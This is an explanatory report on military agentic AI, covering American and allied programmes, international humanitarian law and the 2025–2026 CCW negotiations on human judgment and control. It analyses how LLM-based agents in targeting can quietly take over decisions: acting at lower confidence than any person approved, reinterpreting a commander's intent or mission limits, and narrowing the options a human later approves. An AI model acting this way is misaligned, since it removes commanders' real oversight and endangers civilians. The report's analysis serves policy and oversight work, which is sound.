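# Which military uses of agentic AI should be prohibited because they leave no room for human judgment

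## What agentic AI is and where armed forces use it

Agentic AI is artificial intelligence that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own sub-tasks and tools with little human instruction. A system of this kind is called an AI agent. Businesses use agents to write software and answer customers' questions. Armed forces, especially those of the United States, have begun to use them to run computer networks and are building them into intelligence analysis, planning and targeting.

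Most governments hold that people must decide on and govern the use of force, a requirement usually called something like "human judgment and control". Some scholars and organisations argue that certain military uses of agents cannot meet this requirement and that states should prohibit them. Others think the existing law of war can deal with these uses. Much depends on which task the agent performs, because several of the disputed uses involve no weapon firing on its own.

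### One strike, step by step

"Kill chain" is the military term for the steps of an attack, from finding and identifying a target to deciding, striking and assessing the result. Suppose a truck-mounted rocket launcher has fired at a town, and a commander wants it stopped. The first step is to find it. A drone camera shows a long vehicle under some trees, a radar detects movement on a nearby road, and someone mentions a reload in an intercepted radio call. Analysts then have to work out whether the vehicle is the launcher, a decoy or a timber lorry, and track it as it moves. Staff officers compare which aircraft or batteries could reach it in time and what each munition would do to the houses nearby. The commander decides whether to attack and, if so, a crew fires. Afterwards a drone flies back over the site, and analysts judge whether the launcher still works.

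Most of those steps involve data fusion and battle management. Data fusion means combining reports from many sensors and other sources into one picture of what is where. Here, it means working out whether the vehicle under the trees, the movement on the road and the radio call concern one truck or three. Battle management means assigning sensors, units and weapons to tasks as a fight develops. For example, one drone watches the road, one battery attacks the launcher, and somebody accepts that another sector goes uncovered.

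Armed forces want to automate this work because there is so much of it. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* also quotes Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, as saying that before such software, staff spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

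### How an LLM-based agent works

The agents at the centre of the dispute rely on a large language model (LLM) for planning and interpretation. An LLM is a program trained on enormous amounts of text that responds to text with more text. On its own, it takes no further action. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* illustrates the difference with holiday planning. A generative tool suggests the best time to visit Italy, while an agent also books the flights, reserves the hotel and adjusts the itinerary.

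An agentic system adds three things to a model. Tools let the model do things outside itself, such as searching a database, running code or directing a camera. Memory holds earlier steps and observations. The orchestration layer determines what happens next, which tool or sub-agent to call, and when to ask a person. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) describes these parts running as a loop in which the model takes in the context and the operator's intent, plans the steps, uses a tool, observes the result, assesses it against the goal, and repeats the sequence if the goal is still unmet.

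In the launcher example, the loop might begin when the commander types, "Find whatever hit the town this morning and give me ways to stop it." The model breaks this into tasks and first searches the radar log for the launch point. The log returns a grid reference beside a wood. The model checks this against the goal and, because no vehicle has been found yet, calls another tool, which sends a drone to look. The drone's picture is poor, so the model requests an infrared pass. The loop ends when the model assesses the result as sufficient or the orchestration layer sends the commander a question. Designers can write some of those questions into the code, but others depend on how the model interprets the situation.

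Several specialised components would probably share the job. In Davidovic's example, one component reconciles speed readings. A radar reports a vehicle at 45 mph and a visual tracker reports 38 mph. The component has been told in plain language that the system is tracking trucks off-road, so it treats the two readings as the same truck, measured from different angles and with different delays. Older fusion software needed a hand-written rule for each pair of sensors.

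*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) discusses at length two properties of the loop that set an agent apart from ordinary software. First, each step's output feeds the next, so small variations accumulate, and two runs from an identical start can produce different results. Second, an agent that keeps its memory from one watch to the next changes in service, even if nobody updates it.

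### Agents, autonomous weapons, decision aids and trained tools

News reports and official statements often run four things together. The launcher helps to separate them.

| System | What it does about the launcher | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon system | Once activated, identifies the truck, selects it and attacks it without further human intervention | Activates the weapon, and may limit its area, duration and target types |
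| Decision-support system | Shows the truck on a map and recommends a battery to hit it | Formally decides whether to attack |
| Rule-based or trained targeting tool | Draws a box round anything in the video that resembles a launcher, or sounds an alarm when a vehicle crosses a line | Fixes the task in advance and works out what to do with each detection |
| AI agent | Plans the search, directs sensors, weighs conflicting reports and ranks the options | States the goal, answers questions that come back, and may approve the result |

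The labels overlap because they classify different things. "Autonomous weapon" describes the final step of the kill chain, "decision support" describes who formally decides, and the distinction between a trained tool and an agent concerns how the software produces its output. An agent can therefore be part of a decision-support system or a weapon. A weapon can also be autonomous without containing an agent. For example, a munition that circles an area and dives on any radar transmitter follows no plan of its own. Rickli and Knappe (2026) write in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* that a system can be autonomous without being agentic, but cannot be agentic without some autonomy.

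Trained tools and agents are harder to tell apart from outside, since both may send their results to the same map. Davidovic distinguishes them by how their goals are set. Programmers had to anticipate what an older system would look for, such as an object crossing a perimeter. A commander could not tell it halfway through an operation that a hostage might be on one of the trucks and ask it to work out which. An LLM-based agent can act on that request by searching every camera feed for the colour of the hostage's clothing, and return a probable answer with reasons. Richard and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, although they exclude narrow rule-based systems, classical machine learning and one-off chatbot replies. Anyone drafting a prohibition will have to decide how to treat systems that fall between these and clear cases of agents.

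### Shaping a strike without firing

In the launcher example, an agent could do the searching while a human commander keeps the decision. Two roads lead out of the wood and one drone is free. The agent sends it east, so a truck on the northern road goes unseen. It merges a radar track and a drone sighting into one vehicle, though showing two suspects would have given the commander a reason to hesitate. It accepts an 80 per cent match without a second look. It drops the option of waiting until the truck has left the houses, because its plan prioritises speed. It then displays three ways to strike within ten minutes, and the commander picks one.

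A person made the decision and the software fired nothing, but the software had already chosen the truck, the level of certainty to attach to it, and the alternatives to compare it with. It may have chosen well, and a tired staff could also have sent the drone down the wrong road.

Richard and colleagues likewise argue that an agent that chooses which sources to query acquires a share of the decision rights, because its choice determines what information the commander has to reason with. The agent fires no weapon in any of their five invented but realistic scenarios. In one, it maintains the shared map for a group of warships and queries whichever radar or sonar it rates most likely to fill a gap. In another, it turns a campaign objective into courses of action by delegating to sub-agents for supply, strike options and intelligence collection, and revises the results without being asked as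 the enemy moves. Davidovic goes further and argues that four features of such agents (initiative, interpretation, goal-directedness and dynamic memory) displace human judgment in the parts of the kill chain where the agents operate.

### The American programme

The clearest official statement of intent is a memo of 9 January 2026 from the US Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025. The memo launched seven "pace-setting projects", including Agent Network, which is to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

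The rest of the memo is about speed. It directs officials to make new commercial models available to the forces within 30 days of public release. It creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and lists testing and certification rules among the policies that can slow fielding. It tells staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than fielding AI with "imperfect alignment". Contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use", a phrase that led to a public break with Anthropic. CSIS reports that the Pentagon was already using Anthropic's model Claude on classified networks, that the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and that it went to court after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. The unclassified text of the memo does not require human judgment over the use of force.

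In June 2026 the Department of War announced Agent Network, a project to use AI agents in battle management and targeting. According to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds", but will not autonomously select or strike targets. The project's partners include three regional commands (Pacific, Southern and European), and its contractors are Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Lumbra, a newer orchestration firm. The department promises rigorous testing "throughout development and fielding", which suggests that Agent Network is between a plan and a working system. It is still the clearest public evidence that a major military wants to use agents in the targeting process, before the decision to fire.

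### Systems in the field

Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that grew out of Project Maven, is the system with the best-documented use in war. It combines data feeds (179 at US Central Command in 2024, according to CSIS) into one map. In the same interface, a user can select a target that computer vision has detected, compare strike options by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch its effects. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with about 20 people rather than more than 2,000.

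*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported in September that the number of users had doubled since January. It also reported that the Pentagon's AI chief credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, an average of about 340 a day. The Marine Corps expanded its Maven licences from 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

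It is less clear how much of this is agentic. Maven includes an Agent Studio, which gives users LLM assistants with access to data and tools, and Claude has served as the language model. Rickli and Knappe cite reports that the LLM proposed hundreds of targets in the Iran war and ranked them by importance. But officials' figures combine the work of language models with that of older computer vision, and they cover the number of strikes but not mistakes. CSIS says Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates to support this.

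Other large numbers have little to do with targeting. Nichols (2026) reports in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general portal to commercial models, had reached 1.5 million users by August. That figure counts staff with access to a general assistant, not people directing strikes with agents.

### Prototypes and sales claims

In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, offered $100 million in prizes for software that lets one person command a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles in ordinary language. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the aim was to let any service member give such orders, without a trained pilot for each drone or robot boat. In the unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan asked for control through "plain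 language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". Companies compete in successive sprints and drop out if they fail one.

The release does not specify an LLM, but Davidovic infers that LLM-based agents are the obvious and perhaps the only way to meet the request. That inference seems right. On 19 November the department announced that the programme had advanced, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The announcement describes industry demonstrations and an evaluation but does not mention use in combat.

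Several other American projects are at a similar stage. Thunderforge, which the Defense Innovation Unit commissioned from Scale AI in March 2025, uses agents to simulate war plans and refine courses of action. The US Air Force's *DAF Battle Network as lethal as ever, says C3BM leader* describes a design event for AI tools that help operators choose the best available weapon against an identified target. Vincent (2026) reported in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that technologists working beside the staff of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, prototyped dozens of apps during the Iran war.

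Army Cyber Command is already expanding its use of agents to run networks. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that it has also "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team made up of agents, which is still a plan. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) cites internal documents showing that the Army wants to use hacking agents against adversaries. On the public evidence, these agents are also still only planned.

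Marketing makes it harder to tell which military systems use AI agents. The defence company Anduril sells Lattice as a battle-management platform that connects thousands of sensors and weapons, filters what they report, recommends sending a drone when the data are poor, and passes tasks to connected systems, including autonomous weapons. Davidovic uses Lattice as the main example of what an LLM-based agent could take over, but knew of no public evidence that one runs at its core. Although Anduril's description sounds like an agent, structured pipelines and trained models can do everything in it, so a ban on LLM-based agents might not affect Lattice at all.

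### Outside the United States

Evidence from other countries is more limited, and most of it concerns data-fusion platforms. Ukraine's forces have used Palantir's MetaConstellation to combine drone footage, sensor data and open sources into a map of probable Russian positions, which soldiers receive on a tablet. Rickli and Knappe also mention reports that Ukrainian manufacturers are working on LLMs for drone navigation. NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025, and Britain announced a partnership with Palantir on decision-making and targeting that September, according to the Wikipedia article *Project Maven*. In simulation research in China, a university team reportedly used the DeepSeek model to generate 10,000 battle scenarios in 48 seconds. None of these cases establishes that an LLM-based agent is running part of a kill chain in the field.

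In joint guidance, security agencies in the United States and four allied countries recommend using AI agents mainly for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and warn specifically about introducing them into defence, according to Digital Watch's summary, *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. But many Pentagon offices are starting to deploy agents, and staff can build their own, according to an intelligence security official quoted in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026). The official expected that governing all these agents would be nearly impossible.

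## What human judgment and control requires

The requirement that people govern the use of force rests on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, and on proposed standards for autonomous weapons. IHL, which long predates AI, imposes duties that somebody has to carry out in every attack. The newer standards, proposed by governments and campaigners, address how much of that work people must do themselves. States have not agreed on a treaty on autonomous weapons, so of the two, only IHL is internationally binding.

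### Why the law calls for judgment

The rules of IHL that matter most here are distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets them out most fully. The United States and Türkiye never joined the protocol, but the basic rules bind them as customary law.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A rocket launcher is a military objective almost anywhere. Most objects are harder to classify, because the protocol's definition depends partly on how the object is being used. The object must contribute effectively to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A timber lorry can become a lawful target when it carries rockets and stop being one when it goes back to carrying timber.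 Similarly, a soldier who surrenders, or is too badly wounded to fight, is no longer a lawful target. A system that correctly identifies the lorry or the uniform on camera may still miss that the lorry is carrying timber again or that the soldier has surrendered.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage" that the attacker anticipates. There is no agreed formula for weighing one against the other. Suppose the launcher from the earlier example stands 30 metres from a farmhouse where a family is asleep. If its crew is loading rockets to fire at the town, destroying it may save dozens of lives. If it has broken down and the crew has left, destroying it tonight gains very little. The house, the munition and the likely casualties are the same in both cases, but the lawful answer may differ. Software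 can estimate the blast, perhaps better than a staff officer can, but the value of the attack depends on the commander's plan and on what the enemy is likely to do next.

The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. What is feasible depends on the circumstances. A second drone pass might take four minutes, which a commander can spare if the target is a parked launcher but not if the launcher is about to fire. The duty continues after the order to attack, since a bus may turn onto the road while the munition is in the air.

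None of this proves that a person must approve every shot. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, holds that autonomous weapons do not violate international law as such and that forces can make some of the assessment beforehand. A commander who sends a radar-seeking munition over an empty stretch of sea can make most of the assessment before launch, because little is likely to change. Over a town, the same assessment may be out of date within minutes. The paper locates the difficulty in decisions that arise during an operation, especially complex legal ones. It also records the reply of the weapons' supporters, who expect machines to be faster, more precise and less error-prone.

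The law requires an assessment of the particular situation and holds people answerable for it. It is much less clear how soon before an attack a person must think about it, and in how much detail. The newer standards are attempts to answer these questions.

### Three standards compared

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it on 25 January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an operator as a person, as Sari (2026) points out, so software cannot fill that role. Senior officials must also review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding.

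American officials told other governments in 2018 that no fixed level of human judgment is "appropriate" in every context. A ship's crew facing incoming missiles may have only seconds to respond, so the captain switches the defences to automatic and nobody approves each interception. The captain exercises judgment in deciding to switch them at that time and place. The directive therefore allows a weapon to select and attack targets by itself if people have exercised enough judgment over how, when and where to use it.

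Campaigners for a treaty usually prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 popularised from 2013. It was meant to rule out token control, such as an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on. No treaty defines the phrase. The Bundestag researchers group the proposed criteria under headings that include understanding the system, predictability, monitoring, effective ways to intervene, and the attribution of responsibility. These criteria require more than a reasoned decision at the start. A commander may have excellent grounds for launching a weapon and still fail to meet several of them if nobody can predict what the weapon will do next or call it back.

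The third standard comes from talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 the convention's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafted elements of a possible instrument. Its text of 18 December 2025 calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control", and lets the amount of each depend on the context.

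A person can exercise judgment without having control, and vice versa. An artillery officer who weighs a target carefully and then fires has exercised judgment, but has no control over the shell in flight. A supervisor watching forty drones with an abort switch has some control, but can exercise hardly any judgment if she knows nothing about the village beneath them. Both cases need a closer look under the December formula.

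### Whether the American requirement survives

The status of the American standard became doubtful in 2026. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, has said that the Department of War's January memo apparently removed the requirement for human judgment. But the memo's unclassified text does not mention the subject, and that omission does not repeal the directive that set the requirement. In June, President Trump signed a national security memorandum ordering the department to update the directive within 90 days, which suggests that it was still in force.

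The government had published no new version by late September, according to a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that relays a Washington Post article (谭, 2026, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*). The 2023 requirement was therefore still the published policy then, and the deadline for replacing it had passed or was about to.

The directive is less binding than it sounds. It is departmental policy and not statute, so the waiver board created by the January memo could set parts of it aside. Officials were also rewriting the directive in the same months that, according to 谭, American diplomats in Geneva pressed to remove safeguards resembling several of its clauses.

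### The December 2025 text, measure by measure

The GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) turns the Geneva formula into a list of practical measures in its *Rolling text* (2025), the version dated 18 December 2025, on which the group had found only provisional consensus. The text first prohibits certain weapons and uses, including inherently indiscriminate weapons and any use whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. It then states that human judgment and control "is needed" to keep the remaining uses lawful. This version moved human judgment and control into the same part as the prohibitions, one of the changes the Chair explained, as covered in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026). The wording on the measures is softer, since states "should" take them and the list is open-ended.

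For example, a brigade commander might want to send armed drones into a valley to find and destroy rocket launchers, without anyone approving the individual attacks.

Under the December text, states should operate such weapons within a responsible chain of command and control. A human has to assess the legal obligations, particularly the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets, and the chain of command has to give due regard to ethical considerations. In the valley, this means that a commander authorises the mission and somebody competent has considered what the drones may mistake for a launcher. The measure sets no time for that assessment, so it could take place an hour before the drones find anything.

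Those responsible for using the weapon must be able to **anticipate and control its effects** "adequately". The December text lists four limits that would help: the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope, and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake autonomously. For example, a commander might allow attacks only on multiple rocket launchers, in one valley, for two hours, and no more than three times. The limit on target types supports distinction between military targets and civilians. The time limit keeps the commander's information about the valley from going out of date, and the geographical limit lets the staff check where civilians live. The cap on engagements matters most if the other safeguards fail, because a drone that mistakes farm machinery for launchers can then make that mistake only three times. All four limits depend on what the staff know about the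 area, since two hours may be reasonable in an evacuated valley but reckless on a road full of refugees.

**Human control requires mission parameters that the system cannot significantly change.** Without human intervention, the drones may not decide that the valley is empty and move on to the next one, or add supply lorries to the list of targets. The December text specifically mentions changes through real-time machine learning. "Significantly" leaves room for minor adjustments, such as flying round a storm. How much this measure restrains an AI agent depends on how the commander words the goal, and a broad goal can remove most of the restraint. If the order is to destroy launchers, an agent that turns to ammunition lorries has changed the mission. If the order is to stop the rocket fire, the agent can attack the lorries and arguably stay within its parameters.

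States should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that loses its radio link could satisfy this measure with a timer, even if nobody can call it back. Even when people can deactivate a weapon, they must first notice a reason to do so.

Under the last measure in the December list, states should restrict the weapons to a defined perimeter, which partly repeats the geographical limit. They should also restrict them to military objects, to reduce the likelihood of harm to civilians.

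The December text also includes measures for the rest of the weapon's life, such as legal reviews before deployment, testing in realistic simulations, training, interfaces that people can understand, and steps against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. The limits on a mission depend on these measures, though they are easier to overlook. A commander who has never seen how the drones behave in fog cannot anticipate their effects in fog, even if the order confines them to a tightly defined valley.

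### What changed by September 2026

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists three drafts after the December text: another rolling text in June, a draft report in July and a revised draft on 3 September. The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September. The table compares the December wording with the main changes that participants and press reports describe.

| Subject | Text of 18 December 2025 | September 2026 |
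|---|---|---|
| What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system | A "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components | Adopted report: weapons and components "operating together" |
| Making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States "shall refrain" | The Chair cut the paragraph from the draft of 3 September |
| Changes to mission parameters | The system cannot "significantly" modify them | The draft of 3 September uses the term "material" |
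| Ethical considerations | Due regard within the chain of command | Removed on the last day, according to the Washington Post |
| "Predictable" and "reliable" operation | Neither word appears | Removed on the last day, according to the Washington Post |
| Human review of targets that AI has identified | No separate provision, but a human assesses legal obligations | Removed on the last day, according to the Washington Post |

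The adopted report kept the core requirement. When the Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the report a week later, he described a requirement of "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law, together with measures for exercising that control and judgment. His remarks appear in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript and therefore not an official record.

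The day before adoption, he had explained why he was cutting the paragraph on manufacture, according to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, but "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. He left the subject for possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the cut.

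The last-day deletions are more contentious. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), an Indian news agency's summary of the Washington Post article, describes nearly 15 hours of revision by American and Russian diplomats after officials had switched off the UN cameras and asked civil society observers to leave. Each delegation had about ten legal experts. The Post relied on documents it reviewed and three people familiar with the talks, and neither government responded to its questions. Austria's public remarks give this account some support. In the United Nations transcript, its delegate complains, without naming countries, of deleted paragraphs and of partly fundamental changes that "a few delegations" brought at the last minute.

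"Predictable" and "reliable" were not in the December text, so negotiators must have added them in 2026 before they were deleted. The clause on ethical considerations was in that text, so its deletion removes something the group had provisionally accepted. The deletion of the provision on reviewing targets is the hardest to assess. Read literally, the provision would have required a person to check each target before an attack, and a weapon that waits for such a check hardly fits the definition of an autonomous weapon. It may have meant something narrower, such as checking that a class of targets is military.

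The new definition could matter a good deal for AI agents. Paragraph 25 of the adopted report covers any set of weapons and other technology "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target, with deadly results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The lawyer Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that this is looser than the old wording, which referred to functional integration. That phrase suggested parts that a weapon needs to work, as a missile needs its launcher. The new wording could also cover a passing sensor and a distant analytical program that join a missile battery for a single engagement. States might then have to legally review equipment that nobody built as a weapon. In den Bosch maintained that the meaning had not changed. Sari's reading seems more natural, but even under it, the definition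 excludes an agent that only advises a commander.

In den Bosch also explained on the record how to tell a person's choice of target from a machine's, according to an automatic UN transcript. He said that a "specific group of targets" in paragraph 25 means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A category within which the system finds its own targets is different. "Those three launchers by the bridge" would be a human selection, while "any launcher in the valley" would leave the selection to the drones, even though a person wrote the description.

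### The dispute over what the words require

States adopted the report by consensus without agreeing on what its central phrase adds to the law. On 4 September, shortly before adoption, Türkiye's delegate said that the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript. Türkiye also understood the paragraph on mission parameters to permit autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human had authorised. It opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

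The claim about constant control is the less controversial of the two. The December text does not require constant control, and its limits on duration and area would make little sense if it did, because they are useful when nobody is steering. Even Austria's position that humans must always remain in control does not have to mean that someone operates the system at every moment.

It matters more whether human judgment and control are a separate requirement or only a means of complying with IHL. Suppose the drones in the valley destroy three launchers and harm no civilians, but nobody assessed the valley beforehand or understood how the drones choose. If judgment and control are a separate requirement, the commander has breached it whatever the result. If they are only a means of compliance, it is hard to identify anything that went wrong beyond a failure to take precautions, which happened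 to have no consequences. The December wording gives Türkiye some support because it ties judgment and control to compliance with international law. But under that wording they are also necessary for compliance, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that good enough software could do without them.

Russia's position is close to Türkiye's. In the United Nations transcript, its delegate called human control important but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods, and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. bdnews24 (2026) reported in March that the United States also considers existing law sufficient, while other states want new rules to close what they see as gaps in accountability. Austria warned that a collection of national interpretations could undermine the law. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged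 that the final report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. A week before the report was adopted, the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes respect for IHL, had published a list of critical elements for a binding instrument.

Türkiye's statement does not bind other states. Any state could have blocked the report, but nobody can cite its adoption as proof that all states accept a duty of human control going beyond IHL, because Türkiye put the opposite view on record before joining the consensus. The report went to the CCW's Review Conference in November with that disagreement unresolved.

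### Four reasons for wanting a person involved

People disagree partly because they want human judgment for different reasons. Davidovic has argued that calls for human control often fail to state its purpose, and that institutions need to settle that purpose before they can design the human's role. Four common purposes are safety, responsibility, dignity and institutional stability.

In the valley example, the commander has authorised attacks on rocket launchers until 3 a.m. With ten minutes left, a drone finds a long truck beside a farmhouse, with three men lying on the ground next to it. They may be a sleeping launcher crew or farm workers at harvest time.

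When the purpose of human control is safety, the person's job is to catch mistakes. This person doesn't have to be a commander but needs information the drone lacks, perhaps from a second camera or from knowing that workers here sleep outdoors in August, and enough time and authority to stop the attack. If trials showed that the drones misidentified fewer trucks than tired staff did, safety might even favour keeping people out of this decision and assigning them to testing instead.

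Responsibility falls on someone else, most naturally the commander who chose the valley and the hours, provided that the commander understood the drones well enough to foresee a case like this one and was free to refuse. The commander could be asleep by now and still be responsible. Waking a duty officer and allowing ten seconds to press "approve" would add a person to the process but make matters worse, because the officer would take the blame for someone else's choice.

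Even if the machine is accurate and the commander is accountable, people concerned with dignity may still object. On this view, somebody should consider the people targeted as human beings before deciding to kill them, and a commander who approved a category of vehicle two hours earlier has not done that. Dignity therefore requires a person who looks at the particular case at the time of the attack and is able to show mercy. Critics reply that gunners have shelled people they could not see for more than a century. If that is acceptable, a general decision to attack a position may be enough for dignity too; otherwise, the same objection applies to much of ordinary warfare as well as to drones.

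Institutional stability means keeping an armed force functioning, with orders, discipline and political authority running through people who understand what the force is doing. A single decision hardly affects it. It depends on the work, over months, of many officers throughout a brigade who can explain afterwards why its drones attacked, who will report a bad pattern of strikes, and who still make enough decisions themselves to take over when the system fails.

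A single approval step could therefore serve one purpose but not another. The GGE's measures also serve some purposes better than others. The limits on targets, area and time mostly serve safety, and the chain of command serves responsibility and the institution. The December text offered less support for dignity, with only a general reference to the principles of humanity and the public conscience, and the clause on ethical considerations that American and Russian diplomats reportedly removed.

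## Why some agents may leave no effective human judgment

A person can approve every strike and still have little influence on what gets hit. Davidovic builds an argument on this about one kind of system doing one kind of work: LLM-based agents that carry out data fusion, intelligence analysis or battle management in lethal operations. She accepts that other military agents may be compatible with human control. The argument runs in four steps:

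1. Whatever else the requirement of human judgment means, human judgment must at least form part of the explanation of why forces struck a particular target.
2. Data fusion and intelligence analysis largely determine which target they strike.
3. When LLM-based agents do that work, initiative and interpretation move from people to the machine.
4. Armed forces therefore cannot use LLM-based agents for that work and still meet the requirement.

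States disagree about what human judgment requires, so Davidovic's opening premise is meant to be a minimum that all of them could accept. She uses "explanation" in its ordinary sense, to mean the factors people would point to first if asked why things turned out as they did. Being necessary for an outcome is not enough to be part of its explanation. If a clerk has to forward the agent's message before anyone can fire, the strike could not happen without the clerk, but nobody would mention the clerk to explain why one truck was hit and another was not.

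### Four features and what each displaces

Davidovic distinguishes two kinds of authority that move to the machine. Normative authority is the right and power to make choices that matter morally or legally, such as whether to attack. Epistemic authority, in her slightly unusual sense, is the right and obligation to form the beliefs behind those choices, such as whether a vehicle is a launcher. An officer who orders a strike based on a belief that software formed formally keeps normative authority but had no part in forming the belief. She traces the shift to four features that also make LLM-based agents useful.

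Initiative is an agent's ability to act where a person's input would otherwise be needed, and to decide when to ask for it. Designers of an older system might fix a threshold of 90 per cent confidence, below which the software has to stop and ask a person. In Davidovic's example, an agent recalls that tree shade previously altered the colour of the same type of vehicle, so it proceeds at lower confidence or sends another sensor. If it proceeds at 75 per cent, no person has decided that this is enough for a vehicle in the shade. Both factual and moral authority pass to the agent, because how much certainty an attack needs is a moral question as well as a factual one.

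Interpretation means making sense of unstructured material such as radio transcripts, operators' notes and drone footage. Suppose a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy" and an intercepted fuel request mentions a different number of trucks. Older software might average the figures or discard one, while an agent might conclude that the mismatch itself is tactically important. Authority over what the evidence means then shifts from people to the agent. People also find it harder to see how the agent reached its conclusion, because the model is opaque and two runs on the same material can give different results.

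Davidovic extends the point to an agent's own rules. If a rule in ordinary language requires the agent to consult a person when civilians are near, a language model may still have to interpret "near". But engineers can write checks that no language model interprets, such as one that locks the drone controls until somebody enters a code. She recommends such checks, so how much initiative an agent has is partly a design decision.

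Goal-orientedness means breaking a goal into smaller ones and reordering them as conditions change. An agent ordered to maintain air superiority over a sector might set itself surveillance, threat identification and interception tasks, then put interception first when a new radar track appears. Davidovic worries that the agent reinterprets the commander's intent as it does this. Normative authority shifts from the commander to the agent, because the order of the tasks determines which area goes unwatched and who bears the risk.

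Dynamic memory lets an agent use earlier observations and decisions to interpret new ones. For example, an agent that rated an area low-threat six hours ago may raise the rating because a new radar pattern resembles one that preceded an ambush elsewhere. An observer who has never heard of the ambush sees different assessments of two situations that look identical, and cannot easily tell whether the agent had more information or made a mistake. Memory displaces both kinds of authority because it changes how the agent interprets evidence and orders.

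### The hostage on the truck

These features combine in Davidovic's example of the commander looking for a hostage. Three cameras have picked up a small amount of blue consistent with the hostage's clothing, and the agent has to work out from this which truck the hostage may be in.

She does not describe the steps between the order and the answer. The table adds them with invented details: six trucks, a blue jacket and an intercepted phone call. A "choice" here is a point at which the agent could have acted differently.

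| Stage | What the agent chooses | What it could have done | Main feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the order | Takes "these trucks" to mean the six now on the road | Included a seventh that turned off ten minutes ago | Interpretation |
| Planning the search | Looks for the hostage's clothing | Looked for extra guards | Goal-orientedness |
| Directing sensors | Moves the only drone to truck 4 after the first glimpse of blue | Kept it over the whole convoy | Initiative |
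| Combining sightings | Treats three glimpses of blue as one jacket | Treated them as three views of a blue tarpaulin | Interpretation |
| Using the past | Raises the odds because this group once moved a captive in its fourth truck | Ignored a single precedent | Dynamic memory |
| Handling a conflict | Gives little weight to a call that places the hostage beside some rockets | Alerted the commander | Interpretation |
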